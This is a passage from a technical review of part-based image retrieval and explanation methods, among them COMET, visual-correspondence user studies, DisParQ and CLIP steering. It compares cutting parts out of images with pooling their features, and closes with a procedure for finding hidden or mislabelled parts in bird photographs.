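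COMET also scores the importance of each part. For one photograph, the *local importance* of part $j$ for species $k$ is the inverted distance between the part and its prototype, so a closer part scores higher. The *global importance* for a species inverts the average distance over many photographs. On CUB, the beak, belly and forehead most often ranked highest. Cao and colleagues give examples that match what birdwatchers would point to: the nearly circular beak of the parakeet auklet, the striped belly of the Cape May warbler and the shaggy crest of the belted kingfisher.

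These scores are easy to misread, because a part can be close to its prototype without helping the decision. Suppose COMET has to choose between Field Sparrow and Chipping Sparrow based on only two parts.

| Part | Distance to Field Sparrow prototype | Distance to Chipping Sparrow prototype | Importance for Field Sparrow (1 ÷ distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Belly | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

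By inverted distance, the beak is five times as important as the belly. But the odds of Field Sparrow over Chipping Sparrow depend only on differences between distances:

$$\frac{P(\text{Field})}{P(\text{Chipping})} = \exp\big((0.2-0.2)+(2.0-1.0)\big) \approx 2.7$$

These odds depend only on the belly, not the beak. To choose which part ranking to look at, someone should therefore compare each part's distance to the predicted species with its distance to the runner-up. A high importance score means only that the part looks typical of the species.

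Cao and colleagues support the importance scores for birds with examples only. They checked the scores numerically on mouse cells, where the "parts" are groups of genes with related functions. On average, COMET's 20 highest-scoring groups included 71% of the groups that a separate statistical analysis had identified as relevant.

### What the two rankings retrieved

Only one figure directly compares a part ranking with a whole-image ranking, and it uses the beak. The upper row shows the photographs whose beak embeddings are closest to the prototypical beak, and the lower row shows those that rank highest by the whole-image concept. Cao and colleagues conclude that the beak ranking finds photographs whose beaks resemble the prototype, while the whole-image ranking "often" reflects similar surroundings. They don't give the species or the number of photographs ranked. All the species in these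 examples came from the test set, so the network had not trained on them.

Another example ranks chipping sparrow photographs by belly. The closest ones clearly show a belly that looks like the prototype, and the most distant ones show only a small part of the belly. The example includes no whole-image ranking for comparison, so it shows that the belly ranking is sensible but not that it is better than ranking by whole image.

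This is weak evidence for a general claim. "Often" could mean three pictures in five or nearly all of them, and readers can't tell how the figure was chosen. A count of how many neighbours shared the query's scenery under each ranking, compared with a base rate, would have been stronger evidence.

The joint training may also put the whole-image ranking at a disadvantage. COMET's training rewards a correct total over 16 distances, and 15 of them already describe the bird. The whole-image distance can therefore depend on the background without reducing accuracy much. A network trained only on whole images has to separate the species with that one distance, so its ranking might depend less on the background. Tests of ordinary networks by Cvejic and colleagues and by Rueda-Toicen and colleagues make the general finding credible, but COMET's figure alone would not establish it.

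### A box that is mostly bird

The averaging model gives a reason to expect the improvement. In the earlier example, Image A showed another Field Sparrow in different scenery and Image B showed a different species on a similar branch. With the bird filling a fifth of the cells, B was closer to the query, by 0.52 to 2.60. Now suppose the software averages only the cells in a box around one part and that the bird fills 70% of the box. If the squared differences stay as they were, the distances become

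$$A:\; 0.7^2 \times 1 + 0.3^2 \times 4 = 0.85$$

$$B:\; 0.7^2 \times 9 + 0.3^2 \times 0.25 = 4.43$$

The Field Sparrow now ranks first by a wide margin. The box can include some scenery, since any share of bird above about 41% would be enough to rank it first with these numbers.

The background still matters, however. It accounts for 0.36 of Image A's distance of 0.85, or 42%. This does no harm here because B's part is so different from the query's, with a squared difference of 9. For a part that varies little between species, the margin may be too small. Keeping everything else the same, B returns to first place whenever its squared part difference falls below

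$$\frac{0.85 - 0.3^2 \times 0.25}{0.7^2} \approx 1.69$$

A's own part difference is 1. If B's is 1.5, B's beak is less similar, but B still ranks first because of the branch. Sparrows have fairly similar beaks, so the scenery could still determine a beak ranking of sparrows even though the bird fills most of each box.

A fixed-size box also contains different amounts of the bird in different photographs. A box around the beak of a distant bird may include the whole head and plenty of sky, while in a close-up it may contain little but beak and feathers.

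### Accuracy with and without parts

Most of the paper's numbers measure classification accuracy, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The natural baseline is the prototypical network of Snell and colleagues, which uses only whole-image prototypes. Cao and colleagues also combined the predictions of five such networks, forming an *ensemble*, because adding up 16 distances might help for the same reason that combining models does.

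| Network | Method | 1-shot accuracy | 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | Whole-image prototypes | 57.1% | 76.1% |
| Four layers | Ensemble of five whole-image models | 64.0% | 82.3% |
| Four layers | COMET | 67.9% | 85.3% |
| Six layers | Whole-image prototypes | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Six layers | Whole image plus beak | 68.9% | 83.8% |
| Six layers | COMET | 72.2% | 87.6% |

In the 1-shot test with four layers, COMET gained 10.8 percentage points over whole-image prototypes. The ensemble gained 6.9 points without any information about parts, so voting doesn't explain the remaining 3.9. The comparison isn't exact because the ensemble had only five members, while COMET had 16 concepts. Memory limits prevented a larger ensemble, since each member needed its own weights. COMET used one shared network, so its advantage didn't come from having more weights.

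Adding only the beak, the part most often visible in CUB, to the whole image improved the four-layer network's accuracy by 10% in the 1-shot test and 5% in the 5-shot test. These are probably relative gains, since the paper's corresponding figures for six layers (3.8% and 2.2%) match the relative gains in the table. If so, adding the beak raised 1-shot accuracy from 57.1% to about 63%.

The benefit shrank as the network improved. With six layers, the beak added 2.5 points in the 1-shot test, and all the parts together added 5.8, down from 10.8. Both networks are small by current standards. The main experiments also used photographs reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, about a seventh of the pixels ResNet-50 usually receives, so a beak might cover only a few pixels.

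Unlike the baselines, COMET also needs a mask for each photograph, including the one it is classifying. On CUB, those masks come from parts that people marked. Some of the gain may therefore come from the masks showing where the bird is. Comparing COMET with a whole-image model given a tight crop of each bird would be fairer. When Cao and colleagues used automatically detected landmarks instead, COMET reached 64.8% in the 1-shot test and 82.0% in the 5-shot test, about the same as the ensemble.

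### Why higher accuracy does not mean better explanations

The paper's control experiments suggest that COMET's accuracy does not show that its parts are the right units for an explanation. Besides birds, Cao and colleagues classified mouse cells from gene measurements and news articles from their words, using concepts drawn from biological and linguistic databases. They then replaced those concepts with random subsets of the measurements or words, keeping the subsets that scored as most important on separate validation data.

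| Concepts used (1-shot) | Mouse cells | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole input only) | 64.5% | 58.3% |
| Random subsets | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| Meaningful concepts | 79.4% | 71.5% |

The random subsets, which have no meaning to a person, produced 85% of the gain on cells and 89% on news articles. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a biologist could use the explanation. There is no matching experiment with random boxes on birds, but the results with automatically detected landmarks suggest the same conclusion. COMET still beat its single-model competitors with these landmarks, even though they often landed on background.

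An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that using parts people can name may even lower accuracy. Their classifier compares photographs by five matching patches. It normally selects these by similarity, even if some show background, and on CUB it was right 83.27% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81.5% when they made it use five keypoints marked by people, such as the beak and tail, and was about 82.3% with all 15 keypoints. Nearest-neighbour comparison of whole images, using the same network, had reached 85.46%. That network was much stronger than COMET's and had far more labelled examples, so parts probably help classification most when the network is weak or the examples are few.

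Accuracy also measures the combined effect of all the parts, while a belly ranking shows only one of them. The combined result can be right even if the belly embedding mostly represents the branch, as long as the distances for the other parts compensate.

Part comparisons also can't rely on just any network's patch features. In the PCNN study, Nguyen and colleagues used several similarity measures to choose among a bird classifier's ten most probable species. Matching patches with the classifier's own features gave 54.83% accuracy, compared with 60.20% for its whole-image embeddings. A network trained to judge whether two photographs show the same species reached 87.72%. COMET trains its features for part comparisons, so a standard classifier's features for a belly patch may not rank photographs as well.

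### What people do with matching patches

Cao and colleagues did not test their rankings on users. The closest large study is Nguyen and colleagues' work on *visual correspondences*, pairs of matching patches in two photographs. Their software takes the 50 training images nearest to the query by whole-image distance and divides each image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. It then reorders the 50 images by the similarity of the five best patch pairs and chooses the species by a vote among the top 20. One version, EMD-Corr, compares every patch with every other patch before finding the best overall matching. Another, CHM-Corr, first uses a separate network to find each patch's counterpart.

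The participants were lay people recruited online who had passed a short qualifying test. Each accepted or rejected 30 predicted labels. Half of the labels in the pool were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some groups saw the reordered neighbours with boxes around the matching patches, and others saw the same kind of neighbours without the boxes. About 60 people used each version, for birds and for ImageNet's everyday categories.

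| Explanation | User accuracy, birds | User accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.50% | 81.56% |
| Whole-image neighbours | 64.75% | 75.76% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, boxes hidden | 64.12% | 77.72% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours with boxes | 67.64% | 78.87% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, boxes hidden | 65.72% | 77.56% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours with boxes | 69.72% | 77.23% |

For birds, reordering the neighbours by patches made little difference until the boxes were visible. Showing the boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 and 4.0 points, both statistically significant gains. Software that ranks photographs by a part, such as the belly, but doesn't mark that part might therefore lose most of the benefit. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference and the group without explanations did best, perhaps because people need little help to recognize everyday objects such as toasters.

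Most of the improvement for birds came from catching errors. CHM-Corr users rejected 53.45% of the wrong labels, compared with about a third for users of whole-image neighbours. They also accepted fewer correct labels than people without explanations (85.99% versus 89.87%). Nguyen and colleagues noticed that when most users rejected a correct label, a distinguishing feature, such as the belly stripes of a Field Sparrow, was often hidden in the query image.

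They also suggest that users became more sceptical when the boxes fell on background or other uninformative patches. If that is right, users benefited partly because the boxes showed them when the software was relying on the background. A COMET-style belly ranking would not show this, since its box is always on the belly, whatever else affected the label.

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let users choose the patches. In one example, CHM-Corr labelled a cardinal "Summer Tanager" when it used only patches of the body, but gave the correct label when the user added the beak. But across 1,400 decisions by 18 machine-learning experts, accuracy was 73.57% when they could choose the patches and 72.68% when the patches were fixed, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts rejected about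 60% of the wrong labels either way.

The experts judged the software's label correctly only 52.55% of the time when it stayed wrong after the user's changes, compared with 65.43% when it switched to the right species. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that choosing patches helped little on CUB because most of its birds are centred and clearly visible. Choosing parts might help more for small birds in cluttered scenes, where whole-image rankings are also weakest.

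### Comparing several species, and recognizing a part

The PCNN study changed which species the neighbours came from but not how they were ranked. The 27 participants who saw several species rejected 49.31% of the wrong labels, compared with 22.28% for the 33 who saw only the predicted species. However, they also accepted fewer of the correct labels, 79.78% compared with 90.99%.

Like the boxes, the extra species made people less willing to accept any label, right or wrong. This helped overall in these studies, where about half of the labels were wrong. But if the classifier were right nine times out of ten, the PCNN acceptance figures imply that people would judge about 77% of labels correctly with several species and 84% with one. A part ranking that only made people more suspicious could therefore do well in a study like these and still be unhelpful in everyday use.

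In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system that learns part-like concepts without keypoints or class labels. To test whether people could recognize the part a concept represents, they showed 120 people example patches for the concept and asked which of four regions in a new photograph matched it. The images included birds, cars and other objects. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ and 60% and 53% for two earlier systems, where guessing would give 25%. People can evidently follow many such concepts from one picture to another, but this task didn't involve judging a classifier's label.

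Pardyl and colleagues also measured whether a search starting from one part retrieves the same part in other photographs. On CUB, the top result was the same part 36.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% by chance. Mean average precision, which scores the whole list, was only 9.3%. It rose to 28.1% when the software used appearance to order the candidates that already shared a concept. COMET similarly fixes the part before comparing appearance, but it relies on keypoints annotated by people, which makes the first step nearly error-free.

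None of these experiments tested whether ranking by one named part helps explain a label. PCNN compared whole images, the correspondence studies combined five patches at a time, and the DisParQ participants matched parts without judging labels. A direct test would give all participants the same photographs and predicted species, show one group the nearest training images by whole image and another the nearest by belly, with the belly marked, and compare how well each group tells right labels from wrong ones.

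## Choosing how to locate and embed the part

To rank training photographs by belly, software has to find the belly in each picture and compute an embedding for it. COMET locates parts by drawing boxes around keypoints that people marked. Other systems use segmentation masks that outline the part, regions that the user draws, or parts that a network discovers without labels.

Whichever way the software finds the belly, it can either cut the belly out of the photograph and give the network only those pixels, or run the network on the whole photograph and average the features at the belly's location, which is called *pooling*. This choice determines whether the branch behind the sparrow can affect a belly ranking.

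### Finding the part

A keypoint takes one click, so it is the quickest mark a person can make. It gives the part's position but not its size or shape, so the software has to estimate how large a box to draw. CUB also labels whether each part is visible, which lets the software leave out photographs where a branch hides the belly. A new photograph has no keypoints, so the photographer has to click on the belly or rely on a detector.

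A mask gives the part's extent as well, but takes much longer to draw. CUB has outlines of whole birds but not of their bellies or beaks. PartImageNet, a collection of photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, has outlines for 40 kinds of part in about 20,000 training images. For images without part outlines, people increasingly use vision-language models, which connect images with text, to find a part from its name. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, warn that these models often fail to locate fine-grained parts and produce noisy or incomplete masks. If a bird's mask includes some of the branch it is sitting on, the embedding will include background too, whether the software cuts out the part or pools features inside the mask.

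If you draw the region by hand, you only have to mark the query image. But the training photographs are unmarked, so the software has to search each one for its best-matching region. The regions it finds will resemble the sparrow's belly, but some may be brown wings or dead leaves. To list only bellies, ranked by similarity, the software needs to know where the belly is in every training photograph.

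Discovered parts need no marks, but they have no names, so someone has to look at examples to decide whether a given part corresponds to the belly, the whole underside or nothing in particular.

### Cutting the part out or pooling its features

Let $x$ be a photograph and $m$ a mask that is 1 on the belly and 0 elsewhere. Let $F(x)_u$ be the network's features at cell $u$ of its final grid, which has $N$ cells. Cutting first gives the embedding

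$$e_{\text{cut}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u F(m\circ x)_u$$

Pooling afterwards gives

$$e_{\text{pool}}(x) = \frac{\sum_u m_u\,F(x)_u}{\sum_u m_u}$$

where $m_u$ is the share of cell $u$ that the mask covers.

If we replace the branch with a lake and keep the same mask, the masked picture $m\circ x$ doesn't change, so $e_{\text{cut}}$ stays the same, whatever the network. But $e_{\text{pool}}$ can change, because the receptive fields of the belly's cells extend beyond the belly. Only cutting first ensures that pixels outside the mask don't affect the embedding.

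The guarantee has limits. A box mask still includes any scenery inside the box. The outline of a mask can also reveal the bird's pose, or the shape of a twig that crosses the belly. And if a segmentation network draws the mask, it takes the whole photograph as input, so a new background might change the mask and therefore the embedding.

Cutting also requires more computation. CUB has 5,994 training photographs and 15 parts, so embedding every part separately takes up to 89,910 runs of the network, while pooling takes 5,994.

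Another problem is that the network was trained on whole photographs, which rarely show a belly surrounded by black. If the belly fills 5% of the frame, most cells in the average describe the black area. Cropping the picture to the belly and enlarging it can avoid this, and also gives small parts more cells. A beak 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph is about as wide as one cell of ResNet-50's 7-by-7 grid, but after enlargement it can cover most of the grid. However, enlarging can't add detail, and it hides the beak's size relative to the head. A network may also need the rest of the bird to recognize a patch of brown feathers as a belly.

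Pooling has a different advantage when the goal is to explain a particular label. ResNet-50, for example, computes its label from the average over its 49 cells. If the belly covers exactly $n$ cells, the whole-image embedding is

$$z = \frac{n}{49}\,e_{\text{pool}} + \frac{49-n}{49}\,e_{\text{rest}}$$

where $e_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over the other cells. The pooled belly embedding is therefore a component of what the classifier actually used. The cut-out embedding comes from a picture that the classifier was never asked to label. (For transformers with a separate summary token, the link between pooled patches and the label is looser.)

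It is therefore better to cut out the parts when testing whether the network represents two bellies similarly. But to explain why the network labelled a photograph "Field Sparrow", there is good reason to pool features, as long as one also checks how much the surroundings contribute to them.

### Two systems that cut first

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, built a concept bottleneck model around cut-out parts. A segmentation network splits the photograph into parts, and the software masks everything else before encoding each one. The model then compares the embedding $z_i$ of part $i$ with the embeddings $e_j$ of $M$ learned prototypes, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

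$$q(j \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,e_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,e_k)\big)}$$

Each prototype has its own list of concepts, such as "blond hair" and "wavy hair". Each part gets the concepts of the prototypes it matches, and the model predicts the class from the concepts of all the parts.

Two further steps make the prototypes easier to check. Halfway through training, the software replaces every prototype with the nearest real part from the training images, so people can see an actual picture. The model also decodes each prototype into an image and re-encodes that image before using it, so that the prototype's embedding can't hold information its picture lacks. Sorting the cut-out training parts by their similarity to one prototype is an easy way to add a part ranking.

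People can also correct the prototypes. In one experiment, Colamonaco and colleagues trained on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, and some prototypes learned the wrong digit. Removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%. In a separate comparison, correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

On photographs of celebrities' faces, the April 2026 version scored 78.5% on concepts, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The gap can't be attributed to cutting the image into parts alone, because this version also represents every part with one of only 120 prototypes.

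On CUB, however, the model treats the whole image as a single part. Nothing within the image is masked, so the guarantee about masked pixels has no effect, and the prototypes are no more specific to the beak or belly than a whole-image ranking is. The design works in the experiments with faces and digits, but those experiments don't show that it can isolate a sparrow's belly.

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, describe SEG-MIL-CBM, which finds its own parts from text. CLIP picks the most relevant names from a list of concepts, a detector draws boxes where it finds them, and a segmentation model turns each box into a mask. A network then encodes each masked segment separately. The score for class $y$ is a weighted sum over the segments:

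$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,g_{i,y}$$

Here $g_{i,y}$ is the evidence for class $y$ from the concepts in segment $i$, and $\alpha_{i,y}$ is a learned attention weight. Each term is one segment's contribution to the score, so the explanation uses the same numbers as the prediction. A segment's embedding depends only on its own pixels, but its contribution also depends on the other segments, because the weights for each class sum to 1.

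On Waterbirds, SEG-MIL-CBM reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.0%, a modest gain over the 65.1% of the best other concept bottleneck model in the comparison. The refitted final layer that Zaazou and Thomas tested did much better, but it built on a stronger network and used information about backgrounds that SEG-MIL-CBM doesn't need. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that methods designed purely for robustness can score higher.

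Cutting an image into segments does not by itself stop a classifier from relying on scenery. SEG-MIL-CBM discards masks that are too small or too large, regardless of what they show, so a remaining segment may show the lake behind a bird, and the classifier can give that segment a high weight. The explanation would then list the lake as a separate contribution, whereas a whole-image embedding mixes it with the bird.

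### Ranking by a region drawn by hand

Ulrich and Fong, in *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (2024), let users draw around any region of a photograph and search a dataset for similar regions. The photographer could circle the sparrow's belly and see the closest matches at once. The tool pools after the network has processed the whole picture, in the sense that it selects features by location, but it doesn't average them. It works as follows:

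1. The network computes a grid of features for the query.
2. The software shrinks the drawn region to the size of that grid and multiplies the features by it, which sets the features outside the region to zero.
3. It crops the result and joins the remaining features into one long vector.
4. It slides the same shape across the stored feature grid of every other image, and builds a vector at each position.
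5. It ranks the positions by cosine similarity to the query's vector.

The software joins the features instead of averaging them, so it compares the regions cell by cell. When a region spans several cells, a bird facing left may match poorly with the same bird facing right. Averaging would ignore the arrangement, but it would also confuse regions that contain the same features in different places.

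The method is fast enough to explore a dataset interactively, searching the final ResNet-50 features of 50,000 images in an average of 0.26 seconds on a modest graphics processor. For small parts, the coarse feature grid is a bigger limitation than speed, since a circled beak may cover only one cell, whose features also describe the head.

In one demonstration, Ulrich and Fong searched photographs from wildlife cameras. When they selected an animal, the search found animals at other camera locations with similarities of around 0.9. When they selected a patch of background, only images from the same location scored above 0.7. Different regions of one photograph can therefore produce very different rankings, which a single whole-image ranking would not show.

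Another example used a chest X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart, which the classifier had diagnosed correctly. With the heart selected, X-rays of other patients with the condition tended to score higher than those of patients without it. With a lung selected, the two groups' scores had nearly identical distributions. This is useful evidence about pooling, because selecting the lung should also have separated the patients if the network had spread the information about the diagnosis evenly over the grid. But the example covers only one patient and one network, and Ulrich and Fong describe the tool as qualitative and recommend using numerical tests alongside it.

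### Parts learned without labels

DisParQ discovers parts by grouping the features of DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed. It learns a reference vector $w_n$ for each of 1,024 concepts and assigns every location in a photograph to exactly one of them. Pardyl and colleagues first enlarge DINOv2's grid from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32, then compare the features $z_u$ at each location $u$ with every concept:

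$$A_{n,u} = \frac{\exp\big(-\|z_u-w_n\|^2\big)}{\sum_{n'}\exp\big(-\|z_u-w_{n'}\|^2\big)}, \qquad \chi_n = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_u A_{n,u}$$

Here $\chi_n$ is the average match of concept $n$ over the $H\times W$ locations. The software keeps the 16 concepts with the highest averages, after a correction that stops a few concepts from dominating. Each location then goes to the nearest concept in this set $S$:

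$$p_u = \arg\min_{n\in S}\|z_u-w_n\|^2$$

A location can therefore not be assigned to its closest concept. For example, if a patch of beak has a squared distance of 1.0 to one concept and 1.2 to another, but only the second is among the 16, the patch goes to the second. Small parts seem most at risk, because a part like a beak covers few locations and adds little to the average for its concept. Some of the 16 concepts also go to the background, which leaves fewer for the parts.

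DisParQ stores a part's appearance separately from its identity. For each concept in a photograph, it averages the features over the region, scales this average and $w_n$ to length 1, and subtracts the scaled $w_n$ from the scaled average. It then replaces the difference with a code from a learned table, so two bellies can share a concept but have different codes for, say, stripes. On CUB, a simple classifier reached 89.4% accuracy with the whole description, only slightly below the 90.4% it reached with DINOv2's own summary of the image.

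Pardyl and colleagues' search for matching parts on CUB belongs to a benchmark they call *part-to-part retrieval*. On PartImageNet, a region is an outlined part that covers at least two grid locations, and there are 3,524 of them. On CUB, a region is the single grid location that contains a visible keypoint, and the benchmark samples 8,000 of these. The software describes each region by how often each concept occurs in it, then ranks regions from all other images by cosine similarity to the query. A result is correct if it has the same part label as the query.

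The baselines include three sparse autoencoders with 1,024 concepts each, and CFM, a dictionary of concepts built on a network that also learns from text. PIP-Net and ProtoQuant learn part prototypes and are trained here without class labels. PDiscoFormer also discovers parts but trains with class labels, so its results aren't directly comparable. The "co-occurrence" row uses the true labels only to determine which parts usually appear in the same images. "Top 1" is the share of queries whose first result is correct, and "Top 5" is the share with a correct result among the first five.

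| Method | PartImageNet: top 1 | Top 5 | Mean average precision | CUB: top 1 | Top 5 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.6% | 20.1% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30.2% | 7.1% |
| Co-occurrence | 43.9% | 89.0% | 44.7% | 22.7% | 60.2% | 22.9% |
| CFM | 31.6% | 68.8% | 16.0% | 8.9% | 35.1% | 7.4% |
| MSAE | 41.4% | 82.2% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 37.1% | 7.7% |
| PatchSAE | 41.9% | 83.6% | 11.8% | 9.3% | 34.3% | 7.2% |
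| TopK SAE | 56.2% | 86.5% | 17.2% | 15.5% | 42.9% | 9.5% |
| PIP-Net | 66.6% | 87.7% | 27.0% | 29.8% | 64.3% | 9.4% |
| ProtoQuant | 79.2% | 92.8% | 22.7% | 30.9% | 67.5% | 8.2% |
| DisParQ | 79.7% | 92.4% | 30.5% | 36.8% | 73.7% | 9.3% |
| PDiscoFormer (class labels) | 71.8% | 89.0% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 84.6% | 38.6% |

DisParQ has the best first result among the methods that use no class labels, though its lead over ProtoQuant on PartImageNet is only half a point. On CUB, PDiscoFormer clearly leads on all three measures, helped by labels and larger input images. All the label-free methods have a lower mean average precision than the co-occurrence row, so the lower parts of their rankings are poor.

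The design of the test explains much of this on CUB. Each region there is one location with one concept, so the similarity between two regions is either 1 or 0. DisParQ ranks every region with the same concept first, in random order, and then everything else, also in random order. If the network divides bellies among several concepts, most bellies fall in the second group. Sorting by appearance within a shared concept, which tripled mean average precision on CUB, also raised it on PartImageNet, from 30.5% to 57.3%. Appearance codes without the concept gave only 16.3%. For a belly ranking, the software should therefore match the part first and then compare its appearance.

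It is less clear whether people can use the concepts as names for parts. Pardyl and colleagues checked which keypoint fell in a small window around the strongest response in the images that activated each concept most. The most common part fell in that window in an average of 54.5% of the images where it was visible, compared with 37.3% for the best label-free baseline. In the user study, people matched DisParQ's bird concepts correctly 65.0% of the time, barely more than the 63.6% for PIP-Net, so most of DisParQ's overall advantage came from cars and other objects.

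DisParQ pools features from a network that processes the whole photograph, so it can't guarantee that a part's features come only from that part, as cutting the part out first would. Pardyl and colleagues list this among its limitations: a concept's region can look confined to the belly while its features include information from elsewhere in the photograph.

Their control experiments also suggest that fine-tuning can make a network better at naming objects while making its local features worse at distinguishing parts. Fine-tuning ProtoQuant's underlying network on class labels raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on PartImageNet from 85.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct first results in part retrieval fell from 79.2% to 30.7%. PIP-Net's share fell from 61.3% to 31.7% after fine-tuning without labels. If this happens in a bird classifier, pooling its features may give poor belly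 rankings, but taking the belly embedding from DINOv2 instead would explain DINOv2, not the classifier.

### Vectors that include the surroundings on purpose

Some methods use a part's mask without trying to isolate the part. Local Concept Embeddings, a technique for studying how a network represents a concept across images, computes a separate vector $v$ for each one. It adjusts $v$ until $v\cdot F(x)_u$ is high at locations $u$ inside the concept's mask and low outside it, so $v$ describes what distinguishes the concept from the rest of that image.

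A simple case shows why the surroundings matter. Suppose that every cell on a cat has the features $f$ and every other cell has the features $b$. Fitting $v$ from zero adds multiples of $f$ and subtracts multiples of $b$, so the result is

$$v = p\,f - q\,b$$

for some positive $p$ and $q$. Take two photographs of the same cat with equal $p$ and $q$, one beside a monitor and one on grass. The vectors differ by $q\,(b_2-b_1)$, although the cat's features are identical.

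Searching with these vectors for a cat by a monitor therefore retrieves other cats by monitors. This is intended here, because it shows the contexts in which the network represents "cat" differently, but it would be a failure when ranking images by belly. Even when the mask is precise, the embedding may also describe what is outside it. Averaging the features inside the mask would remove the explicit $-q\,b$ term, and cutting the cat out would also remove anything the surroundings add to $f$.

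### Steering the whole-image embedding instead

Another approach is to retrain the whole-image embedding to rank by one criterion, such as colour or pose, without locating the part. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026) do this with ASK, a method described in *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences*. They prompt a large vision-language model to rate how similar two images are on a stated criterion, using a single digit. They then retrain CLIP so that its similarity scores match those ratings.

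The rating is an average over the possible digits, weighted by the model's probability $p_{ij}(v)$ for each digit $v$:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_v v\,p_{ij}(v)$$

The model rates the similarity of every pair of images in a group, which takes 496 comparisons for 32 images. The resulting table may be inconsistent. For example, the model might rate A as very similar to B, and B as very similar to C, but A as completely unlike C. No set of embeddings can reproduce such a table exactly, so the software first adjusts it to a nearby one that embeddings can match. Training then reduces the squared differences between CLIP's similarities and the adjusted table, while a second term keeps CLIP's matching of images to text close to the original. After training, a search uses only CLIP.

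For one photograph of a car, the encoder trained for colour returned mostly blue cars, and the one trained for viewpoint returned mostly rear views. Ghiasvand and colleagues also measured retrieval of the right breed, model or species in five kinds of image, using classes excluded from the retraining. Mean average precision, averaged over the five kinds, rose from 53.8% to 75.0%, compared with 68.3% when they trained on class labels and 71.7% when they copied DINOv2's similarities. For dog breeds, it rose from 22.1% to 60.2%, but fell to 18.0% when they shuffled the ratings, so the gain came from the content of the ratings. For flowers, copying DINOv2 worked slightly better than training on the ratings (86.8% against 85.8%).

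These results measure overall similarity within a category. Tests of single criteria used human annotations from four datasets, including CUB, where the criterion was wing colour. The CUB score is higher when the birds with the best-matching attributes are among the first ten results. Ghiasvand and colleagues say the annotations support their claim that a prompt can select the criterion. But wing colour correlates with species and with the colour of the rest of the bird, so an encoder could do well by recognizing similar species, without representing the wing separately.

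Steering also leaves the whole photograph available to the network. The training discourages reliance on scenery only as far as the ratings do, and the rating model's input includes the scenery too. Each new criterion requires new ratings and more training. Like any retrained network, the new CLIP can't be used to explain the original network's labels. Steering makes most sense for searching a collection, or for criteria such as pose that have no single location to cut out.

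### Which method suits which purpose

| Situation | How to find the part | How to embed it |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking must exclude everything outside the part | Accurate masks | Cut out and enlarge |
| The ranking should help explain a given classifier's label | Keypoints or masks | Pool that classifier's own features |
| A user is exploring one photograph, and the collection has no annotations | Region drawn by hand | Search the feature grids, as Ulrich and Fong do |
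| A large collection has no part labels | Learned concepts, as in DisParQ | Match the concept, then sort by appearance |
| The question is how context changes a concept | Masks | Local Concept Embeddings |
| The criterion has no single location, such as pose | None needed | Steered whole-image embedding |

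## Using the most distant images to find hidden parts and wrong labels

The nearest images in a part ranking serve as the explanation. The most distant images, whose part embeddings are least like the prototype, can help someone find photographs in which the part is hidden or the annotation is wrong.

In *Concept Learners for Generalizable Few-Shot Learning*, an earlier version of the COMET paper, Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2020) rank photographs of chipping sparrows by belly. They use this ranking, in which the most distant photographs show little of the belly, to support their conclusion that COMET "can be used to detect misannotated or non-visible concepts".

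The evidence is a single figure about one part of one species. Cao and colleagues don't measure a detection rate, and they don't report how many photographs had hidden bellies or how many of those ranked close to the prototype. The figure also illustrates only the conclusion about hidden parts, because it shows bellies that are hard to see but no wrong annotations.

### Parts already flagged as hidden

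When CUB's annotators flagged a part as not visible, COMET's substitute for that part determines where the photograph lands in the ranking.

The main text says that "the prototypical concept" replaces the missing one. If this means the prototype of the same part, the photograph's distance from the prototype is zero. A sparrow with a completely hidden belly would then tie for first place, as if it had the most typical belly of all. If the substitute is instead the whole-image prototype, as in an appendix to the published version, every flagged photograph of species $k$ gets the same distance,

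$$d_0 = \big\|p_k^{(\text{whole})} - p_k^{(\text{belly})}\big\|$$

which could fall anywhere in the ranking. If 20 of 60 photographs were flagged, they would form a block of 20 ties near the top, in the middle or at the end.

On either reading, a flagged photograph's position does not depend on its belly. Anyone using COMET's code should check what it inserts. Whatever it inserts, they should remove the flagged photographs before sorting and list them separately. The most distant images can then reveal only what the annotators missed, such as a belly marked as visible although a twig covers most of it. The distant chipping sparrows are probably such cases, since a little of the belly shows in each.

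The search can find more hidden parts when no person has already flagged them. Cao and colleagues expect it to be particularly useful for automatically extracted concepts. If a detector always returns a position for the belly, every hidden belly gets an embedding of whatever is in front of it, so its image can turn up among the most distant.

### From a ranking to a corrected label

A search of one species for one part could go as follows:

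1. Set aside the photographs in which the part is flagged as not visible.
2. Compute a prototype that a few bad photographs can't move far, for example by taking the median of each coordinate instead of the mean.
3. Sort the photographs by their distance from the prototype.
4. Inspect a fixed number of the most distant ones, say ten, with the box or mask drawn on each.
5. Record why each one is distant.
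6. Correct the label or keypoint, or exclude the label from training.
7. Recompute the prototype and sort again, until a batch contains no new errors.

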